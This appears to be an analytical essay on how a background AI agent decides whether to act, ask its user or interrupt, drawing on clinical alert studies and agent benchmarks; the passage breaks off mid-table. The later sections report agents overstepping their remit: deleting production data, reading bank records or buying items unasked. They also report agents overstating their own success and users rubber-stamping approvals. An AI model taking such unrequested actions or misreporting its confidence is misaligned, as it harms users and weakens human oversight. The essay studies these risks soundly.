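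An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the user can reply while the agent works, whereas searching for the answer would take time away from that work. Asking sooner works better if the agent can withdraw a question once it finds the answer. In another example, this reduced the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the chance that the user had to answer rose from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore not enough to judge it by.

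When several questions are waiting, it isn't always best to ask the most urgent one first. If the agent has a good chance of answering it alone, the user's time may be better spent on a question that only the user can settle. In simulated cases, the average cost of Wang and colleagues' method for coordinating questions was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules. But the researchers assume that every answer is correct. With an inattentive user, early questions would be worth less than in their model.

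If waiting for an answer costs *d* on average, asking beats acting only when (1 − *p*)*qL* is greater than *c* + *d*. In the $200 example, a delay that costs $3 makes it a mistake to ask even a perfectly attentive user. Doctors' thresholds for treatment also fall when delay is dangerous. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study of how doctors treat possible tuberculosis in people with HIV. For a hospital patient with possible disease outside the brain, the doctors' decisions implied a threshold for starting treatment of about 80% if the patient was stable and 3.4% if the patient was unstable.

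In the Electric Elves project, which began around 2000, each member of a research group had a personal agent called Friday that rescheduled meetings and volunteered its user for presentations. At first, when Friday had learned to leave a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then let it act by itself after five minutes without a reply. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) reports that one Friday then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

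The five-minute rule failed because waiting five minutes left the agent no better informed. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with planned sequences of steps, and Friday weighed the drawbacks of each step in advance. For example, it might ask the user, then postpone the meeting once by 15 minutes to gain time, and then decide.

The agent in the running example could handle the higher refill price in the same way. If the tablets run out on Friday, it can ask the user on Monday. If it has no reply by Wednesday, it can order a week's supply, assuming the pharmacy offers one and the user has agreed to this fallback. The user then overpays for at most seven tablets and doesn't run out.

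### Mistakes the user can undo and harm to other people

A mistake usually does less harm if someone can undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what the agent or user could restore or compensate for afterwards. It also warns that an action may hurt people before anyone compensates them, so reversibility is no substitute for judging how severe the harm would be.

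Undoing a mistake also depends on somebody noticing it in time. Suppose the $200 mistake costs only $2 to undo, and the user notices it in time in 90% of cases. The average loss per mistake is then 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $200 = $21.80. With a 1% chance of a mistake, a question could save at most 22 cents, so the agent should act without asking. If the user notices only half the time, the average loss rises to $101 and a question could save up to $1.01, so it is again worth asking an attentive user. The agent can therefore sometimes act first and clearly notify the user afterwards, instead of asking for permission.

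Many actions are only partly reversible. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* warns users to consider an action done once it has reached an external system. An agent can move a meeting back to its old time in a second, but by then eight colleagues may have rearranged their mornings.

The user can't consent on behalf of those colleagues. Let *H* be the harm the action does to other people, whether or not the user wants it. Acting is then worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *H*. The user's approval is good evidence of what the user wants, but it doesn't reduce *H*, because the colleagues still lose their mornings. For some actions, subtracting *H* is the wrong approach. If a friend has told the user about an illness in confidence, the agent needs the friend's permission to pass it on, however useful that would be to the user.

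### Four matters for one agent

The table applies the rule to one matter from each part of the agent's work. The dollar values come from invented inputs, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Matter | Act at once | Ask the user | Alternative | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a shop's newsletter | 0.90 | 0.45 | Leave it: 0 | Act |
| Move a team meeting that clashes with the dentist | −7.00 | 11.40 | Leave the clash: 0 | Ask |
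| Order a second drug whose leaflet warns against the user's tablet | −2.00 | 2.50 | Ask the pharmacist: 78.00 | Hand over |
| Report one night of slightly raised pulse | −4.50 | Same as reporting it | Wait for two more nights: about 0 | Hold |

Misfiling a newsletter costs the user about a dollar. Even if the agent is wrong one time in twenty, asking first would save only about 5 cents per newsletter on average, assuming the user catches every mistake, while each question would cost 50 cents.

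The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user would rather move the meeting than the dentist appointment. Moving the meeting is worth $60 if so and costs the user $30 if not. Either way, it costs the eight colleagues $40 in total. Users know their own preferences well, so *q* is 90%. Asking is valuable mainly because it often prevents a move that nobody wanted.

For the second drug, the agent estimates a 2% chance of serious harm, which would cost $5,000. Ordering the drug is worth $100 if it is safe. The user has only a 5% chance of spotting a real problem, while the pharmacist has a 90% chance and costs $10 to consult. Asking the user is better than ordering the drug immediately, so a designer who compared only those two options would have the agent ask the user, even though asking the pharmacist is better.

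Asking "do you want to hear about your pulse?" worries the user about as much as reporting a high reading, so asking isn't a separate option. The agent estimates that the reading has a 2% chance of mattering, that reporting it would bring a $20 benefit if it does matter, and that needless worry would cost $5 if it doesn't. If the pulse stays high for three nights and the chance rises to 30%, the expected value of reporting rises to $2.50. Waiting is useful here because it brings in new information, provided the reading doesn't call for urgent help.

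### Estimating the odds

The results are very sensitive to *p*. With the inattentive user and the $200 loss, asking is worthwhile once the chance of a mistake exceeds 1.84%. An agent that reports 99% confidence but is right only 98% of the time would therefore act when it should ask.

Agents have misjudged their own work by much more than that. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models assess their finished solutions to 100 difficult coding tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted a 73% success rate and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Telling the models to look for bugs before answering reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced all three, and hard programming problems are not much like calendar changes, so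 the gap may be a different size for newer models or other tasks.

Training can improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to make this prediction on simulated household tasks. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. But an error of several percentage points is still too large when a difference of one point would change the decision.

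A simpler remedy is to ignore the agent's stated confidence and count how often users have reversed each kind of action. If they reversed 3 of the last 300 calendar changes, *p* is about 99%. But the true rate of mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%, a range that includes the 1.84% threshold. A developer can narrow the range by pooling many users' records, but users differ in what they want.

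A small model can make the estimate instead of a language model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, trained one on a network that links a user's actions on a computer to files, apps and web pages. Given one moment when the user needed help and one when they didn't, it scored the first higher about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model they tested in this role. It took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, while the language models took at least 40.

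Liu and colleagues then used the small model to decide when 14 larger language models should make suggestions, and to select relevant context. All 14 improved, by an average of 16.7 points on a 100-point score that penalises both useless and missed suggestions. But timing accounted for only 3.2 points, measured against a version that made a suggestion at every event. The language models that lost the timing comparison were also small, so that comparison doesn't show that a leading model would lose.

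This is good evidence that a low-compute model can monitor events continuously and call a language model only when something seems worth raising, but much weaker evidence that the low-compute model can decide whether to act. Its calibration error was 0.33, so a designer can use its scores to rank events but can't use them as *p* in the rule. The benchmark also tested suggestions, where a mistake is a nuisance, rather than actions such as purchases.

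### Fixed categories or calculation

The loss can be even harder to estimate than the odds. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million has an expected cost of $10, and a one-in-10-million chance, 10 cents. No agent has a long enough record with one user to tell these chances apart. Yet if a question costs 50 cents and the user is perfectly attentive, the agent should ask in the first case but not in the second.

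People also disagree about how bad a given mistake is. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. Turan also chose to count a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm. With that ratio, the policy that scored best sent almost everything to a person. A smaller ratio would have given a different policy.

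Expert judgement doesn't settle where to set the threshold either. De Rooij and colleagues found that calculated thresholds for treating one form of tuberculosis were around 2% to 3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%. One likely reason is that doctors give more weight to a death caused by needless treatment than to one caused by failing to treat. That may be a bias or a moral view that the calculation leaves out. Users may similarly mind a mistake their agent made more than one it failed to prevent.

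This is the main argument for fixed categories, which require a person's decision whatever the agent calculates. They also let users know in advance what the agent won't do alone. The Electric Elves' users wanted this even after Friday's decisions had improved, so Scerri and colleagues let them set "safety constraints" that forbade or required particular actions. A malicious email can also probably shift an agent's estimate of what the user wants more easily than it can make the agent ignore a fixed category.

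Current products rely heavily on categories. Anthropic's automated check is designed never to approve a category of actions that includes sending a user's code or secrets somewhere external. Microsoft tells developers who connect their services to its Copilot assistant to mark any action with side effects in an external system, which removes the "always allow" option. OpenAI says ChatGPT users can allow future low-risk actions in an app, while higher-risk ones may still need confirmation. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) reviewed public material on five coding agents and found none that documented a meaningful calculation of the burden of interrupting the user.

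The argument against categories is that they are crude. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent should consult a person if its confidence is low, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. It counts sending an email as irreversible. An agent that answers 20 routine emails a day would ask 20 times a day, even when the reply only says that the user is running five minutes late. The user might well be approving everything by the time the agent asked about an important email. Requiring the agent to ask doesn't ensure that the person who answers is paying attention or knows enough to judge.

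Fixed categories therefore seem best for actions that are both rare and potentially severe, such as changing a medicine, spending above a set limit or sharing what someone else said in confidence. Because these actions are rare, the agent can always refer them to a person without overloading the user with requests. For each category, the designer should also name a person able to judge the action, which for a medicine means the pharmacist or doctor.

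The remaining actions are common and lower-stakes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks some actions, allows others automatically and sends the rest to a person. The agent could instead use the expected-value rule for many of the actions sent to a person, because the same kinds come up often enough for a developer to estimate the odds from past results, and an error in the estimate would do little harm.

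## Choosing the form, number and timing of interruptions

An agent that has decided to contact its user still has to choose how forcefully to interrupt, how many questions to ask and when to deliver each message. These choices affect one another. For example, a user who gets minor news in an evening summary receives fewer phone notifications and has less reason to dismiss the next one unread.

### Passive notices and dismissible alerts

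The mildest form of interruption is a passive notice, and the strictest is a hard stop. A dismissible alert, such as a phone notification, falls between them because it interrupts the user but lets them carry on after a swipe or a click. An agent can also put a hard stop on its own work, for example by refusing to order a drug until the pharmacist replies.

The evidence for passive notices is weak. Every study of passive prescribing alerts in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* had positive results, but none was a randomised trial. Only interruptive alerts have support from randomised trials, perhaps partly because researchers mostly test those. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found 96 randomised trials of alerts in patient-record software, and 80 of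 them used interruptive alerts.

A passive notice also does nothing if nobody looks at it. In online surveys, often fewer than 10% of people open the optional explanations that come with difficult questions, according to *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026). Passive notices therefore suit news that the user could miss without harm, such as which folder the agent put a newsletter in.

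Prescribers see alerts that interrupt them, but often don't act on them. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) compared 22 studies that had checked patients' records for a change in the prescription. On average, prescribers made the change after 38.7% of the pop-ups that interrupted them and 61.6% of alerts with other designs.

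This doesn't show that a gentler message to the same person works better. Only seven of the studies tested other designs, and in four of those a pharmacist received the alert and advised the prescriber. A pharmacist can drop irrelevant alerts and word the rest politely. Two others sent the alert by fax or post, and in the last one the prescriber started the check.

Common improvements to pop-ups did not clearly help, including severity labels, buttons for making a likely correction, and mandatory reasons for overriding the alert. Requiring a reason may achieve little. Hussain and colleagues cite a study of prescribers who had overridden an alert by saying they would monitor the patient. The study found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases.

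Clicks are also a poor measure of whether an alert worked. In one hospital study, prescribers accepted 18% of alerts by clicking a button in the pop-up but followed the advice after 47%, according to the records. Some may have dismissed the alert and corrected the prescription later, though others would have made the same change without it. A user might swipe away a notice that their tablets are running low, then phone the pharmacy an hour later. The agent should check whether the refill went through before it counts the notice as ignored or sends another.

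### Severity tiers

Severity tiers match the form of an alert to the danger it warns of. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals whose software used the same information on drug interactions. At one hospital, the most severe alerts were hard stops, moderate ones interrupted the prescriber and asked for a reason, and the mildest appeared on the screen without interrupting. The other hospital used the same interruptive alert for all three levels. Prescribers accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the one without.

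Prescribers accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the hospital without. But the tiered system used a hard stop for these alerts, which prescribers could not refuse, so the 100% doesn't show that the alerts persuaded anyone. The moderate alerts are a fairer comparison because prescribers could override them at both hospitals. They accepted 29% of these with tiers and 10% without. This is encouraging, but other differences between the hospitals may have affected the result.

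Other evidence is less favourable. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts this result with a study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones. Hussain and colleagues found no clear benefit from tiers across the studies they reviewed. Perhaps a label such as "severe" does little by itself, and tiers help mainly when lower-tier alerts stop interrupting people. If so, marking some notifications as important will help little when the agent still sends all of them to the user's phone.

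Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses tiers in a tool called AI Consult. A language model checks the clinician's notes and decisions during the visit, and the tool shows one of three colours:

- **Green** means that the model has no concerns, and the clinician can simply carry on.
- **Yellow** marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** marks a possible safety problem. The clinician has to look at the explanation before continuing, but can then disagree with it.

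*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had it. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they reported feeling afterwards. The comparison tested the whole tool, so it can't show how much the colours contributed beyond the model's advice. PATH, a non-profit health organisation, has worked with Penda on a separate randomised trial of whether patients do better with the tool.

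The three colours are still a sensible model for an agent. Most checks end in green and need no attention, and even after a red alert the clinician only has to look.

 

### Hard stops

Hard stops change behaviour much more than ordinary alerts do, but they can also delay care. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a nearly hard stop on orders that would combine the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. Clinicians who wanted to go ahead usually had to call the pharmacy. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians dropped the order (did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes) after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% under the usual practice.

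The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group who needed warfarin or the antibiotic received it late. None of them came to harm. Across the group's 194 alerts, clinicians dropped about 85 more orders than they would have at the usual rate. Whether that justified the four delays depends on how many of the 85 combinations would have caused bleeding, but the main result counted orders rather than bleeds.

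Results for one hard stop may not apply to another. Chen and colleagues use the term for any alert that the user must interact with before proceeding, which would include Penda's red alerts, whereas Strom's hard stop required a phone call. Of the 80 trials of interruptive alerts that Chen and colleagues found, 19 included a hard stop in their broad sense.

An agent's hard stop can also delay treatment. Suppose the agent won't order a second drug until the pharmacist replies, but the pharmacist is away until Monday and the user needs the drug on Saturday. The agent should tell the user immediately that it has not placed the order and explain how to reach another pharmacist or the doctor who prescribed the drug. Otherwise, the user may assume the drug is on its way.

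### Interruption budgets

Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted fewer alerts as well as less disruptive ones. The most direct way to make an agent interrupt less often is an interruption budget, a cap on the optional questions it may ask in one task or period. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested budgets of one, two and three questions per task.

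In the study, eight language models handled customer-service tasks in retail, air travel, phone support and online shopping. Another model played the customer, who opened with a general request and gave further details only when asked. For example, a shopper might ask for milk or cream and mention a dietary requirement or price limit only if the agent asked about it.

The budget covered only questions that the agent chose to ask, not exchanges that the company's rules required, such as checking the customer's identity. Once the agent had used up its budget, the software blocked further optional questions and prompted the agent to proceed with the information it had.

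#### What a question costs

Two agents can ask the same number of questions and place very different demands on the user. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate an attention cost for each question:

$$\text{cost} = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{r}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v}{10}\right)$$

Here *r* is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how worthwhile it is, from 0 to 10. A language model assigns both scores. A question gets a high *v* only if the agent needs the answer, can't find it in the conversation or look it up, and can expect the user to know it. Each question carries a penalty of 1 to 3 units, and a task's penalty is the total for all its optional questions.

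Suppose the agent in the running example asks, "Your usual refill has gone up from $15 to $22. Shall I order it?" If this question scores 18 for readability and 8 for value, it counts as 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3 units. Suppose instead that the agent asks the user to "confirm fulfilment parameters for the recurring item", although the user chose home delivery last month and nothing has changed. If this question scores 10 for readability and 1 for value, it counts as 1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 units, almost as much as two questions like the first.

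To check whether the formula matches people's impressions, two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations in which the agents had asked the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher cost to be more tiring 75% of the time. The value score alone matched their judgments 73.6% of the time, and the readability score alone 57.3%, which is not clearly better than chance. The paired conversations differed little in readability, so this is weak evidence that readability doesn't matter. It is better evidence that people find unnecessary questions tiring, although the annotators were reading transcripts as part of their job and were not being interrupted themselves.

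#### What the budgets saved and lost

The table shows the eight models' average results compared with allowing unlimited questions. Reward is the benchmark's score for completing the task, from 0 to 100.

| Questions allowed per task | Attention cost saved | Reward lost | Total reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 92% | 71% |
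| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 94% | 80% |

The last column looks worse than the one before it because the agents could do much of the work without asking questions. They scored an average of 49.4 with unlimited questions and 35.4 with none, so asking added 14 points. When limited to one question, they lost about half of that gain.

Counting each required exchange as one unit also reduces the savings from the three budgets to 38%, 27% and 17%. The agents had about 3.7 required exchanges per task, more than the 2.8 optional questions they asked without a budget. An agent that must ask permission for many actions could therefore stay within a strict budget and still interrupt its user often.

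Zhang and colleagues found that instructing the models to ask sparingly and concisely reduced the demand on attention by only 16%. A budget gives the agent a reason to pack several questions into one message. With a budget of one, 64% of messages contained more than one question, compared with 52% without a budget. But this only slightly weakened the effect of the budgets, which still reduced the demand on attention by 68%, 47% and 32% when each question was counted separately.

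The best question budget depends on how well the model asks. In the phone-support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 on average and gained 5.5 points over asking nothing, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Across all four kinds of task, a three-question budget lowered GPT-6 Astra's reward only from 74.4 to 74.3, but a one-question budget lowered it by about 8 points. A designer who switches to a better model may therefore want to raise the budget.

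The effect of limiting questions also depends on the task. In online shopping, a single question kept 93% of the benefit of asking, since one message could cover several preferences. In the other three settings, it kept only 20% to 35%. Zhang and colleagues also tested five models on research tasks in which the user held between 2 and 20 clues. Limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16% and lowered reward by 3.1 points. A limit is less useful when the user has a lot to tell the agent.

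#### Checking whether the user has already answered

A budget limits how many questions the agent asks but doesn't stop it from wasting them. Zhang and colleagues added a check that compares each proposed question with a memory of the task. The memory holds the user's request and replies word for word, a summary of what the agent has found, and links to the evidence. In a second call, the same model reads the memory and either approves the question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it. It blocks a question if the answer is already in the memory or the agent can look it up.

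At the same budget, this check reduced the attention cost by a further 13% and lowered the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with low value scores but only 5% of those with high ones. When the model reviewed its questions without the memory, the agent earned less reward than an agent with no review at the same attention cost. In phone-support tasks, GPT-6 Astra often asked again for a phone number that the customer had already given, and the word-for-word record nearly eliminated these repeats.

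The check sometimes blocked questions that the agent should have asked. In the shopping tasks, it treated options listed on a product page, such as waist sizes, as the shopper's own preferences. Zhang and colleagues then required the model to give a specific reason for each block, such as an earlier answer from the user, and reward rose by 5.2 points in the three models they tested. But the same rule seemed to lower reward in retail tasks during development, so they used it only for shopping.

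An agent with a long memory could make a similar mistake over time. A user's agreement to pay $22 for last month's refill doesn't show that they would pay $35 now. Storing the user's actual words and the date would be safer than storing a general conclusion such as "accepts price rises".

#### From one task to a whole day

These results come from simulated customers who were present for the whole conversation and never lost patience. The results also depend on how forthcoming the customers were told to be. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the memory check raised reward by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Nobody knows which kind of customer is more realistic.

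A background agent may also work on a dozen tasks in a day. If it can ask three questions about each, it could interrupt the user 36 times without exceeding the cap for any task. It therefore needs a daily cap as well as a cap for each task.

Urgent warnings and questions about actions that always need a person's decision should not count towards either cap. Otherwise, the agent might stay silent about a dangerous drug combination because it had already asked three questions about meetings. The designer should still count these messages separately, because ten a day would be a problem that the cap on optional questions can't solve.

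### Waiting for a break

The same message can disrupt the user's work much more at one moment than at another. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover when interrupted while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when interrupted while working on a program's architecture or security.

One remedy is to wait for a natural break, such as between one part of a task and the next. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2008) tested software that did this. People were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications arrived immediately. The software detected breaks reasonably well but did not reliably distinguish between types of break.

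More recent studies have tested the timing of help from AI assistants. In the survey experiment by Liu and colleagues, 32 people answered general-knowledge questions while sensors recorded their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin. A system used these signals to predict when someone was struggling and offered an explanation written by a language model. Well-timed help raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 62%, and the share of moments when the system missed a need for help fell from 50.9% to 22.9%.

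The researchers compared this help with help that came at random or that they had deliberately mistimed, so the improvement over a simple fixed rule could be smaller. The help was also about the question the person was already trying to answer. A moment when the user is struggling with something else is probably the worst time for an agent to ask about a refill. A background agent could use similar signals, but it would usually need to wait until the difficulty had passed.

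Bui and Evangelopoulos describe two studies of programming assistants. In one, with 65 participants, 90% preferred an assistant that took account of what they were doing, compared with 47% for one that was always present. In the other, software learned how long to wait before suggesting code. Over two months, the share of suggestions programmers accepted rose from 4.9% to 18.6%, and wasted calls to the language model fell by 75%. The fall in wasted calls suggests that much of the improvement came from dropping suggestions nobody wanted, rather than from making people more receptive to the same suggestions.

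An agent can find a reasonable moment without skin sensors by looking for a gap in the calendar or waiting until a call ends. The best time may be when the user opens the agent to ask for something else, because the user chose that moment. Even then, the agent should handle that request first.

### Bounded deferral

Waiting for a break is risky if the break comes too late. Horvitz and colleagues, continuing the work on office software that began with LookOut, proposed bounded deferral. The software holds a message until the user seems to be free, but interrupts at a set deadline even if the user is still busy.

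To set the deadline, the agent can work backwards from the time when the matter must be settled:

$$\text{latest delivery} = \text{time needed by} - \text{time to act} - \text{time to reply}$$

Suppose the user's tablets run out on Friday evening, the pharmacy needs two days to prepare a refill, and the agent allows two days for an answer. The agent must ask about the higher price by Monday evening. If it learns of the price on Saturday, it has two days to find a quiet moment. If it learns on Tuesday, the deadline for asking has passed, so it should ask immediately and allow less time for a reply.

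An agent should decide how long to wait for a reply based on the user's slow replies as well as the typical ones. If half of the user's replies arrive within an hour but one in ten takes more than a day, an agent that waits only an hour will often have to act without an answer.

Deferring a question can make it worth asking. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a question is expected to save $2, and that asking it takes $3 worth of the user's attention during a meeting but only 50 cents' worth afterwards. The agent shouldn't ask during the meeting, but asking afterwards gains $1.50 before counting any loss from the delay, so it is worthwhile if the delay loses less than that.

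### Batching

An agent can also collect several messages and deliver them together. In a two-week experiment, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019, *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*) randomly assigned 237 people to receive their phone notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day or not at all.

Compared with people whose phones worked as usual, those who received notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, productive and in control of their phones, and were in a better mood. People who received no notifications got few of these benefits and felt more anxious and more afraid of missing out. That is a reason not to reduce an agent's messages to zero, since people may worry about what it isn't telling them.

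Participants reported these results themselves, and they could tell how often their notifications arrived. The experiment also changed notifications from every app on the phone. An agent that batches only its own messages will probably have a smaller effect, because the other apps will keep interrupting.

Batching can cause unexpectedly long delays. If the agent sends summaries at 8 a.m., 1 p.m. and 6 p.m., a message that just misses the evening summary waits nearly 14 hours. The agent should therefore send a message separately if the next summary is due after the message's latest acceptable delivery time.

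The public-health trial of messages to clinicians suggested that the agent should also send a serious warning separately, even if it could wait. In a summary, the agent should put questions that need an answer before news that doesn't.

### Settings for the running case

The table is based on three summaries and at most three optional questions a day. Designers can adjust these starting numbers, and users should be able to change them too.

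| Matter | Form | Cap | Latest delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has filed a shop's newsletter | Passive notice in the activity log | None needed | No deadline |
| The dentist has moved a check-up by half an hour on a free afternoon | Line in a summary | One mention | The evening before the check-up, or before the old time if that is sooner |
| A team meeting clashes with the dentist | Dismissible question | One question, within the daily three | Noon on the working day before, so that colleagues have time to rearrange |
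| The usual refill costs more | Dismissible question | One question and one reminder, both within the daily three | Monday evening, if the tablets run out on Friday evening |
| A second drug's leaflet warns against the user's tablet | Hard stop on the agent's order, a question to the pharmacist and a separate alert to the user | Outside the cap | Immediately, and before the first dose |
| The user's pulse is slightly raised for one night | Passive notice in the health record | None needed | No deadline, but the agent checks again after the third night |
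| The user's pulse is slightly raised for three nights | Line in a summary | One message, unless the readings get worse | The morning after the third night |

Sometimes the agent will have more questions than the cap allows. Suppose it has one question left on Monday, and it needs answers about the refill and Tuesday's team meeting by that evening. It can fall back on the week's supply that the user has already agreed to for the refill, but it has no fallback for the meeting, so it should ask about the meeting.

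## Asking for approval, and why people stop checking

An approval request protects users only if they check what they are approving. In August 2026, Anthropic published evidence that people using Claude Code often don't. By default, an automated check called auto mode now makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's evidence comes from programming, but a smaller study of people supervising an everyday assistant found a similar, milder problem.

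### What people approved and what they missed

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission to do something, such as run a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

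Approval rates, like override rates, can't show whether people are checking, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the automated check's verdicts on the same commands.

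Testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the check blocked 89%. The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, fewer than the roughly 16 expected from their overall rate. Those commands were probably hard for people for the same reason they were hard for the check. A person who clicks through requests is therefore a poor backup for an automated check.

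The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to spot. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start. The decline is consistent with alert fatigue, but it doesn't prove that any individual became less careful.

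Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. For each session, a model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

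### How far to trust the comparison

The contrast between single requests and plans is weaker than it looks, because a plan contains many decisions and the user may reject it over any one of them. Suppose users object to 3% of individual steps and reject a plan whenever they object to something in it. They would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39) without paying more attention to each step. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to improve it, since the user can say what to change and Claude keeps planning.

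The experiment is better evidence because the right answer was always to refuse, but the testers were not working on their own projects. They may have reasonably assumed that a command couldn't do much damage in an environment someone else had set up for a study, and they might have looked harder at one that could wipe their own files. On the other hand, knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. I expect owners to do better than 13.6%, but their rate would have to be more than six times as high to match the check.

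Anthropic also sells the replacement. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which makes the product more useful. The "clearly dangerous" commands may also be easier for the check to catch than the mistakes agents really make. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the company's staff wanted. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the planted commands. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

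The comparison of flagged sessions is the weakest evidence. Users chose auto mode themselves at the time, so they may have been more experienced or doing different work. The result also depends on how often the safety systems flagged each kind of session, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't give. For example, if they flagged 10 in 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall (0.72 sessions per 1,000, against 0.63 in manual mode).

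Willison, an independent programmer and blogger, accepts that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Vonk had already chosen auto mode for himself, but notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to people who have never thought about whether to use it.

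Surveys of developers at work partly address the objection that the testers had nothing to lose. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of the 203 developers surveyed said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and this difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Warning users about the risks may therefore do little to make them check.

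People may stop checking partly because they have to do two things at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users have to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and appropriate. A background agent makes this harder because its requests usually have nothing to do with what the user is trying to do at that moment.

### People supervising an everyday assistant

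Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people more like the user in the running example. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including inbox tasks and a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

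| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
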